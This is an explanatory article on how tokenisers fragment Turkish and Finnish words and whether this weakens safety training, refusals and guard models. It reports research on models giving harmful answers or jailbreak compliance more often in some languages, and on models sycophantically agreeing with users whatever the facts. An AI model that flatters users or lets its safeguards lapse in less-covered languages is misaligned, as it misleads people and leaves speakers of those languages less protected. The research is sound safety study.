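# Tokeniser fragmentation in Turkish, Finnish and other agglutinative languages, and its effect on AI safety training and refusals

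## Suffixing languages, tokens and safety training

A program called a tokeniser splits every prompt into tokens before a large language model processes it. A token is often a whole common word, but sometimes a piece of a word or a single byte. Most common English words are a single token. Turkish and Finnish can express in one word what English expresses in a phrase, and their words tend to be split into more tokens, sometimes at points where no speaker would divide them. Developers also train these models to decline harmful requests, and most of the public data for that training is in English. Does the way tokenisers split words give Turkish and Finnish speakers weaker protection?

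*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if a model represents safety concepts only loosely, across many token fragments, the refusals it learned in training will fail to trigger. This is plausible but hard to test, because languages with heavily fragmented words often also have little training data, which could cause the same failures on its own.

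### How Turkish and Finnish build words

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning, such as a stem or a suffix; English "cats" has two, "cat" and "-s". An agglutinative language builds words by adding a chain of suffixes to a stem, and most of these suffixes have one function each. Turkish and Finnish are both agglutinative but unrelated, so Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) chose them for *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* to check that their results did not depend on one language.

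The Turkish for "from our houses" is *evlerimizden*. The Finnish for "in our houses too" is *taloissammekin*.

| Word | Stem | Suffix 1 | Suffix 2 | Suffix 3 | Suffix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *evlerimizden* | ev "house" | -ler (plural) | -imiz "our" | -den "from" | |
| *taloissammekin* | talo "house" | -i- (plural) | -ssa "in" | -mme "our" | -kin "too" |

Suffix order is fixed within each language but differs between languages. Turkish puts "our" before "from". A Finnish noun takes its plural marker, then the case ending, then the possessive, then particles such as -kin, according to Uusi kielemme's *The Order of Finnish Suffixes*, a guide for learners.

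Every slot in the chain multiplies the number of forms. Finnish has fifteen cases, marked by endings that mostly serve the same purpose as English prepositions. *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words* (2024) gives *talo* in twelve of them, singular and plural, which makes 24 forms. Each can take one of five possessive suffixes or none, which makes 144 combinations, though a few share a spelling. Particles can then be added to the end, sometimes several to one word. In 1996 the linguist Fred Karlsson generated the forms of *kauppa* "shop" by computer, and his list, cited in *Morphology complexity*, has 2,253. Verbs have even more forms. Oflazer's *Spelling Correction in Agglutinative Languages* gives about 12,000 for a Finnish verb.

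Oflazer counts only about 170 basic forms of a Turkish noun, excluding those made by derivation. Derivational suffixes can turn a noun into a verb and the verb into an adjective, and the result can take suffixes again, sometimes in a loop. With derivation included, another linguist whom Oflazer cites arrived at millions of forms. Turkish verbs can carry eight or nine inflectional categories, such as tense and person, which is about twice the average maximum for the 145 other languages in a comparison that *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (2020) cites. In an example he admits is exaggerated, Oflazer adds eleven morphemes to *uygar* "civilised" to describe someone behaving as though they belonged to the people we might be unable to civilise.

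Leaving aside short uninflected words such as conjunctions, a word in ordinary Turkish text averages about ten letters and two suffixes, and most of the forms the grammar allows never appear even in a large collection of text. Rare forms are the difficulty for a language model, because a prompt can contain a stem that occurs thousands of times in the training text with a chain of suffixes that occurs there twice or never.

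Vowel harmony adds more spellings, because a suffix's vowels adapt to those of the stem. The Turkish plural is -ler in *evler* "houses" but -lar in *kitaplar* "books", and "our" has four spellings (-imiz, -ımız, -umuz, -ümüz). Mäkinen's *Finnish Grammar* shows that the Finnish suffix for "in" is -ssa after *talo* and -ssä after *vene* "boat".

Turkish stems mostly stay the same when suffixes are added, but Finnish stems often change. *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen, 2025) describes the main reason, consonant gradation, in which p, t and k alternate between a strong and a weak form depending on the suffix. *Kukka* "flower" becomes *kukan* "of the flower", and *ruoka* "food" loses its k in *ruoan*. The dictionary the paper follows sorts Finnish nouns into 49 inflectional classes. A program that matches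 strings of letters can confuse two nouns or miss one, as with *mato* "worm" and *matto* "carpet" in the paper's tables. The string *mato* begins both *matojen* "of the worms" and *matoissa* "in the carpets", but it does not appear in *madossa* "in the worm".

### Tokens, pretraining and safety training

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and must represent every possible text with them. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, sets out the options for Turkish. A vocabulary of whole words would need an entry for every suffixed form and would still miss many. Single characters cover everything but make the text very long and hide the boundaries between morphemes. Developers therefore use pieces of intermediate length, which common methods such as byte-pair encoding choose by their frequency in a sample of text.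 Altinok's example of a good split is *evlerimizden* divided into the four tokens *ev*, *ler*, *imiz* and *den*. Frequency alone does not guarantee this split, because a tokeniser could instead produce "evl" and "erim" if those strings were common in the sample.

Fragmentation, the splitting of a word into several tokens, can go wrong when the tokeniser breaks the word into many pieces, which raises fertility (the average number of tokens per word), or when it splits the word in the wrong places.

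In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model can continue any text, including a request for instructions on making a weapon. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, partly by showing it example refusals to imitate and partly with preference pairs.

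A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a set of these pairs in 12 European languages. They had language models write harmful questions covering 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to refuse, wrote the preferred answer to each question, and a copy of that model with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the harmful one. After filtering, they had more than 4,000 pairs per language. Training on the pairs adjusts a model's parameters to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. Because the model processes text as tokens, it learns to refuse from particular token sequences, and in most published data those sequences are English.

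Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A company can put one in front of its main model to stop harmful prompts and another behind it to catch harmful answers. Researchers also use guard models as judges. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, both to filter their pairs and to score the models they tested, and used GPT-4o-mini to resolve disagreements. These measurements are somewhat circular as evidence of how tokenisation affects safety, because guard models have tokenisers too, and one that misreads Finnish would miscount the harmful answers that another model gives in Finnish.

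Resource level means how much training text exists for a language. Shah and colleagues sort 38 languages into three tiers: 19 with extensive pretraining text, such as Spanish and Arabic; 14 with moderate to limited text, such as Hindi and Tamil; and five, including Khmer and Lao, that are almost absent from the data used to teach models to follow instructions. Researchers define these levels differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues classify Polish as low-resource, along with Latvian, so a "low-resource" result from one study may not apply to the languages given that label in another. The amount of text in a language can also vary by type. Turkish and Finnish have plenty of web pages for pretraining, but that is little indication of how many example refusals exist in either.

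### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that the tokeniser weakens protection for Turkish and Finnish speakers runs as follows.

1. Tokenisers fragment Turkish and Finnish words more than English words.
2. This fragmentation makes models understand the two languages worse.
3. Safety training reaches the two languages less than it reaches English.
4. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in Turkish and Finnish, and guard models classify text in them less accurately.
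5. Fragmentation is a cause of those failures.

Each premise can hold while the next one fails.

There is little dispute that general-purpose tokenisers fragment Turkish. *TabiBERT* (2025) compares the tokeniser of its Turkish language model with that of the multilingual model mmBERT on a million Turkish web pages. mmBERT's tokeniser produced 41% more tokens per word, despite having a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. It is less clear whether the extra tokens harm understanding. If the four pieces of *evlerimizden* are its four morphemes, the split might even help. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives an Arabic example in which a tokeniser designed around morphemes produces more tokens than Llama 3.1's, and raises the question of whether fewer tokens always mean better modelling. However, earlier Turkish experiments summarised in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) found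 that splitting words at morpheme boundaries does not automatically produce a better language model.

A model could handle Turkish clumsily and still receive thorough safety training in it, since developers decide separately what safety data to collect. RefusEU suggests that a small team could produce a few thousand pairs in another language. But Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Resource level explains only part of the shortage. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit by the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, compared safety data in Hausa (low-resource), Swahili (middle-resource) and French (high-resource). Many gaps widened as resources fell, but Swahili, like Hausa, had no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content.

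Models can refuse reasonably well even in languages with little safety data, because training in one language carries over to others to some degree (cross-lingual transfer). The best recent sign of this comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which repeats an older test called MultiJail. The original test found that models were much more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little data. The repeat covered 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, in ten languages, and found that the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages had largely closed for frontier models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 0.04%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human annotators, found that safeguards still tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards)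 and strongest against violations of intellectual property. Neither result supports a large gap in the best current models, though smaller open models may differ.

If a gap in refusals does exist, its cause remains open. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of their harmful requests in English and 33.65% in Slovenian. For the 70-billion version, the Slovenian figure was 7.43%. Both versions use the same tokeniser, which split the Slovenian prompts identically, so tokenisation alone cannot explain the lower rate in the larger model. It may still contribute to the failures, since a larger model could be better at putting fragments back together.

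Shah and colleagues make the most direct case that the tokeniser affects safety, though they measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts, rather than refusal. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with fertility. Their regression includes resource tier, language family and script but not fertility, which they tested only through a separate correlation. That correlation cannot separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of missing data. They also point to Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages. It sided with the user in 19.5% of cases in the low-resource tier, about the same as in the high-resource tier, but in 56.8% of cases in the bottom tier, which includes Khmer and Lao. They call this causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary coverage. The evidence seems weaker than that, because by their own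 account Sarvam-M had specialised training data as well as a specialised tokeniser, and either could explain the result.

Turkish and Finnish would make better test cases than Khmer or Lao. Both have a good deal of pretraining text, and their words break into many tokens, so a shortage of text would be a weaker explanation for any failure. Few researchers have used them this way. Neither is among the 12 languages in RefusEU or the ten in *ROK-FORTRESS*. Part of the evidence has to come from other suffixing languages, including Hungarian, Estonian, Korean, Kazakh and Bashkir, some of which have far less text.

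## How byte-pair encoding splits a suffixed word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most common method of choosing a tokeniser's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenisers, nine of which use BPE, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a way to compress files. Philip Gage's 1994 version replaced the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with a byte the file did not use, then repeated the step. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and looked up the rest in a dictionary, which often failed with new compounds and inflected forms. With BPE, a system could build almost any word out of pieces. The researchers tested it on German and Russian, neither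 of which stacks suffixes the way Turkish does.

### The algorithm

Developers run the learning stage once, on a sample of text.

1. Split the sample into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and count how often each word occurs.
2. Split every word into its smallest units, either characters or bytes. These are the first entries in the vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring units inside the words, so that a pair in a word that occurs 50 times counts 50 times.
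4. Join the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and add the result to the vocabulary.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the vocabulary is full.

Byte-pair encoding produces a vocabulary and an ordered list of joins (usually called merges). Each join adds one entry to the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries consists of 256 bytes, 50,000 entries created by joins and one marker for the end of a text.

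To tokenise new text, the program splits it into words and units in the same way, then works down the list and makes each join wherever it can. It does no counting at this stage, so a word that is common in a user's prompt but was rare in the sample still comes out in pieces.

### A worked example

Suppose the sample contains only four Turkish words: *evler* "houses" four times, *evlerde* "in the houses" three times, *evlerden* "from the houses" twice and *evde* "in the house" three times. If several pairs are equally frequent, the algorithm merges the leftmost one in the word first.

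| Join | Pair | Count | New token | *evlerden* after this join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + v | 12 | ev | ev, l, e, r, d, e, n |
| 2 | ev + l | 9 (tied) | evl | evl, e, r, d, e, n |
| 3 | evl + e | 9 (tied) | evle | evle, r, d, e, n |
| 4 | evle + r | 9 | evler | evler, d, e, n |
| 5 | d + e | 8 | de | evler, de, n |
| 6 | evler + de | 5 | evlerde | evlerde, n |

The last join splits *evlerden* in the wrong place. The pair "evler" + "de" occurs three times in *evlerde*, where -de is the suffix for "in", and twice in *evlerden*, where "de" is only the first two letters of -den, "from". Joining "de" to "n" would have produced the right suffix, but that pair occurs only twice. If the vocabulary is full after six joins, *evlerden* becomes two tokens, *evlerde* ("in the houses") and "n".

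Two more joins would turn *evde* and *evlerden* into single tokens, and all four sample words would then look fine, but the problem would remain for words outside the sample. *Evlerimizden* "from our houses" becomes *evler*, *i*, *m*, *i*, *z*, *de* and *n*, which is seven tokens for four morphemes. (This assumes the vocabulary started with the whole alphabet, since the sample has no *i*, *m* or *z*.) The extra joins do not help because they attach *n* to *evlerde* and never to *de*.

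The rule for breaking ties also affects how words are split. If the rightmost pair were joined first, the second and third joins would produce "er" and "ler", giving the plural suffix its own token. The unseen word *eller* "hands" would then split into *e*, *l* and *ler* instead of five single letters. A real sample is more likely to produce tokens for common suffixes, because -ler follows thousands of different nouns and its letters therefore occur together often.

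Sennrich and colleagues also put a symbol at the end of each word, which the example leaves out. With it, the sixth join would attach that symbol to "de", and *evlerden* would split into *evler*, *de*, *n* and the symbol, with the suffix still cut in two. In their own toy example, which uses the English words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the unseen word "lower" by contrast splits into its stem, "low", and its suffix, "er".

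### Why the joins miss the morphemes

BPE counts strings of letters without distinguishing a suffix from the same letters elsewhere. The "den" in *beden* "body" adds to the same totals as the suffix in *evlerden*. Xu and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Morphological Fidelity in Uralic NLP*, point out that BPE therefore fuses separate morphemes because they often occur side by side. It also never undoes a join, so in the example "evl" and "evle" stay in the vocabulary although they were only steps towards "evler".

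Vowel harmony makes this worse by dividing a suffix's count among its spellings. "From" is -den in *evlerden* but -dan in *bilgisayarcılardan* "from the computer sellers", and it becomes -ten or -tan after certain consonants. BPE counts these four spellings as unrelated strings, so each must be frequent enough on its own to become a token. The most common suffixes probably get a token for every spelling, so this should mainly affect rarer suffixes and combinations of suffixes. Finnish consonant gradation divides the counts of stems too. *Kukka* and the *kuka-* of *kukan* share only their first three letters, so neither form adds to the count of the other's full stem.

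Another cause is the initial split into words, which favours English because BPE cannot join text across it. Sennrich and colleagues introduced this restriction to save computation, and most tokenisers still have it, so they cannot make "New York" one token however often it appears. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) prove in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that a text can never have fewer tokens than the initial split has pieces, whatever the vocabulary size or training data. In English, the restriction protects meaningful units. "From our" is very common, but the space keeps the words apart, and each has its own token that the model can reuse before any noun. Turkish writes the same meanings as suffixes inside one word, where nothing prevents BPE from joining half of the suffix for "from" to "houses".

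Turkish spelling marks one kind of morpheme boundary with an apostrophe, which separates a proper name from its suffixes, as in *Ankara'ya* "to Ankara". A tokeniser that splits at punctuation therefore cuts in the right place. However, some tokenisers, including those of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, have a rule that splits off English contractions such as 's, 't and 'd. When *Ankara'da* "in Ankara" is typed with a straight apostrophe, this rule splits off 'd as if the word were "he'd" and leaves a separate *a*. This happens in the initial split, so no later join can restore *-da*.

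Letters outside the English alphabet also require an extra join. Many tokenisers start from the bytes of UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, in which an unaccented English letter takes one byte but ş, ğ, ı, ü, ö and ä take two. The word *ışık* "light" has four letters but seven bytes. BPE has to join the two bytes of each such letter before it can build longer units from it. These letters are few and frequent, so a large vocabulary covers them early. Even GPT-2's tokeniser, which its developers trained on English alone, has a single token for the ü in *gün* "day", according to the splits that Altıntaş and colleagues list.

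### One vocabulary for many languages

Most language models have a single vocabulary for all their languages, so entries for one language leave less room for the others. If the sample above also contained the English word "the" 50 times, the first two joins would produce "th" and "the". With a limit of six joins, only four would be left for Turkish, and they would get no further than "evler". *Evlerden* would then split into *evler*, *d*, *e* and *n*, and *evlerimizden* would need eight tokens instead of seven.

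Finnish researchers saw this splitting in Google's multilingual BERT, an early language model that covered about a hundred languages. *Multilingual is not enough* (2019) reported that the model needed nearly two pieces per Finnish word but fewer than 1.2 per English word, and introduced a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces for Finnish alone.

Regmi and colleagues measured how languages compete for vocabulary entries, using two tokenisers for Nepali and English. Each had 65,536 entries and was trained on the same text, half of it Nepali. One made a faulty initial split that cut Nepali words at their vowel signs, which left few useful Nepali joins possible. The other left the words whole, so Nepali took up many more entries and English text needed 2.1% more tokens. When Nepali made up 95% of the training text, the increase for English was 11%. The fault does not affect the Latin alphabet, but languages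 compete for entries in any shared vocabulary.

A larger vocabulary does not guarantee a language more entries. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) compared how the tokenisers of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, both with about 128,000 entries, split Ukrainian legal terms. DeepSeek's split the word for "responsibility" into eight tokens and Llama's into four. Over twelve words, DeepSeek's averaged 5.4 tokens per word and Llama's 3.6. Ovcharov attributes the difference to the share of joins that went to Cyrillic text. Giving every language a generous share is also impractical. In *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, Kamali (2026) calculates that just 4,000 entries for each of 340 languages would add up to more than a million. GPT-4o's tokeniser has only about 200,000 entries in total, and Gemma 2's about 256,000.

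These totals also overstate the number of distinct words covered. Gemma 2's vocabulary, for example, has separate entries for "hello", "Hello", " hello" and " Hello", the last two starting with a space.

Giving Finnish its own vocabulary apparently does not completely solve the problem. In *SampoNLP*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) trained separate BPE tokenisers on Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian Wikipedia, with vocabularies of 8,000 to 256,000 entries. They checked how many morphemes from a reference list had their own token and how many the tokeniser always split, then combined the two into a score with a maximum of 1. Finnish scored lowest, at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for Estonian and 0.73 for Hungarian. The reference lists are rough, since a program extracted them from spell-checking dictionaries. Still, the Finnish tokenisers were trained only on Finnish, so sharing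 a vocabulary with other languages cannot fully explain the problem. Nor can long suffix chains, since Hungarian is agglutinative too.

### WordPiece and Unigram

Two other methods are in wide use. WordPiece, the method behind multilingual BERT, also builds its vocabulary by joining pairs, but it chooses the pair that most improves the probability of the training text. In the usual description, it divides the count of a pair by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours parts that rarely occur apart. It can still join letters across a morpheme boundary. In the *evler* sample, the first join would be v + l, which links the end of the stem to the start of the plural suffix. To split a new word, WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. With the vocabulary from the worked example, it would also split *evlerden*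 into *evlerde* and *n*.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large set of candidate strings, gives each a probability, and repeatedly removes those whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text. To split a word, it multiplies the token probabilities in each possible division and picks the division with the highest product. If "evler" has a probability of 0.02, "den" 0.01, "evlerde" 0.005 and "n" 0.01, then *evler* + *den* comes to 0.0002 and *evlerde* + *n* to 0.00005, so Unigram chooses the correct division. BPE cannot make this comparison because it has to apply its joins in order.

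Xu and Kim expect Unigram to favour real morphemes because a suffix that combines with many stems has a high probability of its own. Their results, however, suggest that neither method is reliably better for suffixing languages. They trained small models with vocabularies of 5,000 entries to label parts of speech. One type of model labelled 81% of Hungarian words correctly with BPE and 78% with Unigram. For Komi-Zyrian, a Uralic language of Russia with very little training text, it labelled 67% correctly with BPE and 74% with Unigram.

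### Splits by real tokenisers

The Turkish splits below come from Altıntaş and colleagues. The Finnish ones come from *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words*, a 2024 paper that covers older tokenisers. Poro is a model trained on Finnish, English and code. Hyphens separate the morphemes.

| Word | Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *saat-te-ki* "that is in the hour" | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 | sa, atte, ki |
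| | GPT-4o | s, aat, te, ki |
| | Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | saat, tek, i |
| | XGLM (Unigram) | saat, teki |
| *sayı-sı* "its number" | Llama 3.2 | sayısı |
| | GPT-4o | say, ısı |
| *lyhty-j-ä-mme* "our lanterns" | Llama 2 | ly, ht, yj, äm, me |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | ly, ht, y, j, äm, me |
| | Poro | ly, hty, jämme |
| *tarttuma-ssa-mme* "in our infection" | Llama 2 | tart, t, um, ass, am, me |
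| | GPT-4 Turbo | t, art, t, um, ass, am, me |
| | Poro | t, art, t, um, assamme |

*Saat* "hour" is an everyday word, but four of the six tokenisers split it. Three of them join its second half to the suffix *-te*, producing "atte", a string that also occurs in English words such as "matter" and "attempt". GPT-4o's tokeniser separates both suffixes correctly but splits the stem. Altıntaş and colleagues also tried the misspelling *saatdeki*, with a d where Turkish requires a t. Gemma 2's tokeniser split it into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, a better division than it produced for the correct spelling.

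*Sayısı* is common enough to be a single token in Llama 3.2, but GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into *say* and *ısı*, which happen to be the Turkish words for "count" and "heat". Even a common word may be split differently if the space before it moves. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits *gün sayısı* ("number of days") into its two words, but it splits the typo *güns ayısı* into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*.

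The Finnish splits are worse. GPT-4 Turbo's tokeniser makes six cuts in *tarttumassamme*, none at either of the two morpheme boundaries. The token "am" contains the last letter of -ssa "in" and the first letter of -mme "our". "Art", "um", "ass", "am" and "me" are all English words, which suggests that many of the joins came from English text. Poro's tokeniser, which was trained on more Finnish, produces longer tokens, averaging 3.55 characters on the paper's test words against 2.26 for the GPT tokeniser. It still puts both suffixes and the last letter of the stem in one token, "assamme".

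Larger samples show the same pattern. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) reports that the tokenisers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 split Turkish words at about half of their morpheme boundaries and Finnish words at about three in ten.

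## What fragmentation means and how it is measured

Researchers call a language fragmented when a tokeniser splits its words into many tokens, splits them at points other than morpheme boundaries, or produces tokens too rare for a model to learn well. Shah and colleagues measured only the number of tokens when they linked fragmentation to sycophancy. That number alone can mislead, because a word can have any one of these three problems without the others.

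Splitting *evlerimizden* into *ev*, *ler*, *imiz* and *den* produces many tokens, but the split has no other problem. Every cut falls at a morpheme boundary, and all four pieces are common in Turkish.

GPT-4o splits *sayısı* "its number" into *say* and *ısı*, which puts the cut one letter too early. This is the split's only fault, since the word gets as many tokens as it has morphemes and both tokens are common.

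The clearest example of a rare token is "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", a string in GPT-2's vocabulary. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, think it may come from Reddit communities. Because it is a single token, it can't be split in the wrong place, but a model may see it so rarely that it learns almost nothing about it. A tokeniser that stored *evlerimizden* as one token would create a milder version of the same problem, because the model would have to learn the word from its few occurrences, without help from the thousands of other words that contain *ev* or *-den*.

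Splitting words into smaller pieces usually makes the tokens more common, because short pieces such as single letters occur in many words. Adding long entries to the vocabulary reduces the number of tokens needed for a text, but it can make those tokens rarer.

### Fertility

Fertility is the most common measure:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Altinok works through the sentence *Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük* "We left our houses and returned to Ankara", split mostly at morpheme boundaries.

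| Word | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Evlerimizden* | ev, ler, imiz, den | 4 |
| *ayrıldık* | ayrıl, dık | 2 |
| *ve* | ve | 1 |
| *Ankara'ya* | Ankara, ', ya | 3 |
| *döndük* | dön, dük | 2 |

That makes 12 tokens over five words, a fertility of 2.4. Altinok counts the full stop as a sixth word, which lowers the figure to 13/6, or 2.17. The definition of a word matters this much in every comparison between papers. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does not use fertility to compare languages, partly because no definition of a word is widely accepted. "Ice cream", for example, contains a space but behaves like one word.

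Altinok pairs fertility with a "continuation rate", the share of tokens that do not begin a word. This adds no information, because fertility determines it. Every word has exactly one first token, so in a text with M tokens and N words, M − N tokens continue a word. The rate is (M − N)/M, which equals 1 − 1/fertility. For the sentence above it is 7/12, or 0.58. (Altinok prints 5/13, because the count leaves out the apostrophe and *ya* in *Ankara'ya*. With the full stop included, the correct figure is 7/13.)

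The share of words that a tokeniser splits is more informative. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 71% of Turkish words and 20% of English ones. Given their fertility figures of 2.33 and 1.24, a split word averages about 2.9 tokens in Turkish and 2.2 in English. The gap between the two languages therefore comes mostly from how many words the tokeniser splits rather than how finely it splits them.

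### Fertility in Finnish, Turkish and related languages

In May 2026 Ovcharov measured the fertility of six tokenisers in 25 European languages, using the same set of translated texts and counting words by the spaces between them. The tokenisers were those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.

| Language | Mean fertility | Lowest and highest | Relative to English |
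|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 | 1.00 |
| Hungarian | 2.71 | 2.21–3.14 | 2.20 |
| Estonian | 2.78 | 2.40–3.08 | 2.26 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61–3.41 | 2.43 |

Only Greek and Maltese, at about 3.1, had higher fertility than Finnish. Latvian reached 2.97 although it is not agglutinative, so long chains of suffixes are not the only cause of high fertility.

Ovcharov did not include Turkish. The best recent figures for it come from Altıntaş and colleagues, who used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated by humans into about 200 languages. The last column gives token parity, the number of tokens in the Turkish text divided by the number in the English version.

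| Tokeniser | Turkish fertility | English fertility | Ratio of fertilities | Token parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.33 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.38 | 1.26 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.23 | 1.14 | 1.96 | 1.39 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | 6.49 | 4.40 | 1.48 | 1.12 |

Excluding ByT5, Turkish seems to fragment somewhat less than Finnish. The comparison is rough, because Altıntaş and colleagues used a separate program for each language to identify words, instead of splitting on spaces. Fertility also varies with the type of text. In Ovcharov's tests on Ukrainian, the fertility of GPT-4o's tokeniser rose from 2.45 on news to 2.83 on Wikipedia, although the ranking of the six tokenisers did not change. A difference of a few tenths between two papers may therefore not reflect a difference between the languages.

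Some of these tokenisers are reused for later models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) counts tokens for GPT-5.4 with the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. Newer tokenisers do not always produce fewer tokens. According to Anthropic documentation cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produce roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text. English fertility hardly varies between tokenisers. *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts it between 1.22 and 1.26 for 11 tokenisers, including those of Llama 4 and Gemma 4.

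Tokenisers built only for Turkish produce fewer tokens per word than multilingual ones. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports 1.77 tokens per word on web pages and Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 40,960 entries. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports 1.57 on Turkish exam questions with about 50,000 entries and 1.53 with 64,000. This suggests that a large part of the fragmentation in multilingual models comes from sharing the vocabulary with other languages. But the Turkish tokenisers remain above the English figure, and increasing the vocabulary from about 50,000 to 64,000 entries helped very little.

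Raja (2026), in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, lists lower fertility figures for GPT-4o, about 1.8 for Turkish and 2.0 for Finnish, and marks both as estimates from earlier literature. They look too low. Ovcharov tested six tokenisers, including GPT-4o's, and none had a fertility below 2.61 for Finnish. Altıntaş and colleagues measured 2.33 for Turkish.

### Token parity

A Finnish word can carry the meaning of several English words, so we would expect it to need more tokens. Arnett and colleagues give an extreme example from Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, in which a single word means "They wanted to catch a walrus". A tokeniser that split this word into six tokens would have a fertility of 6 but use no more tokens than the English sentence, which needs at least one for each of its six words.

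Token parity avoids the problem by comparing whole texts with the same meaning:

token parity = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in its English translation

If a tokeniser gives each word of "We left our houses and returned to Ankara" one token, the English sentence has eight tokens and the Turkish one 12. Parity is 1.5, although Turkish fertility is 2.4 times the English figure. The two measures are linked by the number of words:

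token parity = (fertility × words) ÷ (English fertility × English words)

The row for ByT5 shows the distortion most clearly. ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so it cannot split Turkish more finely than English. Its fertility is still 48% higher for Turkish than for English because Turkish words are longer, while its parity is only 1.12.

The ratio of Finnish to English fertility is 2.43. If we assume that 100 English words become 70 Finnish ones, parity is 2.99 × 70 / (1.23 × 100), or 1.70. An actual count from a tiny sample, the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, gives 30 words in English and 23 in Finnish. At that rate, 77 Finnish words per 100 English ones, parity would be about 1.9. On either figure, the fertility ratio considerably overstates the burden on Finnish.

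Altıntaş and colleagues measured parity directly for Turkish. Their fertility and parity figures for GPT-4o's tokeniser imply about 76 Turkish words per 100 English ones. This estimate is rough. All 14 tokenisers in their study processed the same sentences, so they should imply the same word count, but the results range from 66 to 136, with a median of 81. One possible reason is that they measured fertility on separate words and parity on whole sentences.

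Papers often confuse the two measures. Ovcharov writes that the same content costs 2.2 times as much in Ukrainian as in English, but 2.2 is the ratio of the two languages' fertilities (2.66 and 1.23), which doesn't account for how many words each language needs. *The African Language Tax* calls the ratio of fertilities a "premium", a term Petrov and colleagues introduced for the ratio of token counts on the same text.

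The method of averaging can also change a parity figure. Suppose one sentence takes 15 tokens in Turkish and 10 in English, and another takes 6 and 2. The average of the two ratios is 2.25, but the ratio of the totals is 21/12, or 1.75. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) averages the ratios of 997 sentence pairs, which gives short sentences as much weight as long ones.

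The other is the "unknown" token, with which some tokenisers replace any text their vocabulary does not cover. *Inherited Weights* (2026), which measured parity on the Universal Declaration in 31 languages, found that a Brazilian tokeniser called Tucano replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts. This lowers the token count and makes the tokeniser look more efficient than it is. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that the tokeniser of T5, an older Google model, handles Chinese five times more efficiently than English. Unknown tokens are a more likely explanation than the paper's suggestion that the vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. Petrov and colleagues left Chinese out of their results for Flan-T5, a later version of the model, because more than 10% of the characters became unknown. Tokenisers that start from bytes do not have this problem.

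### Unequal token costs

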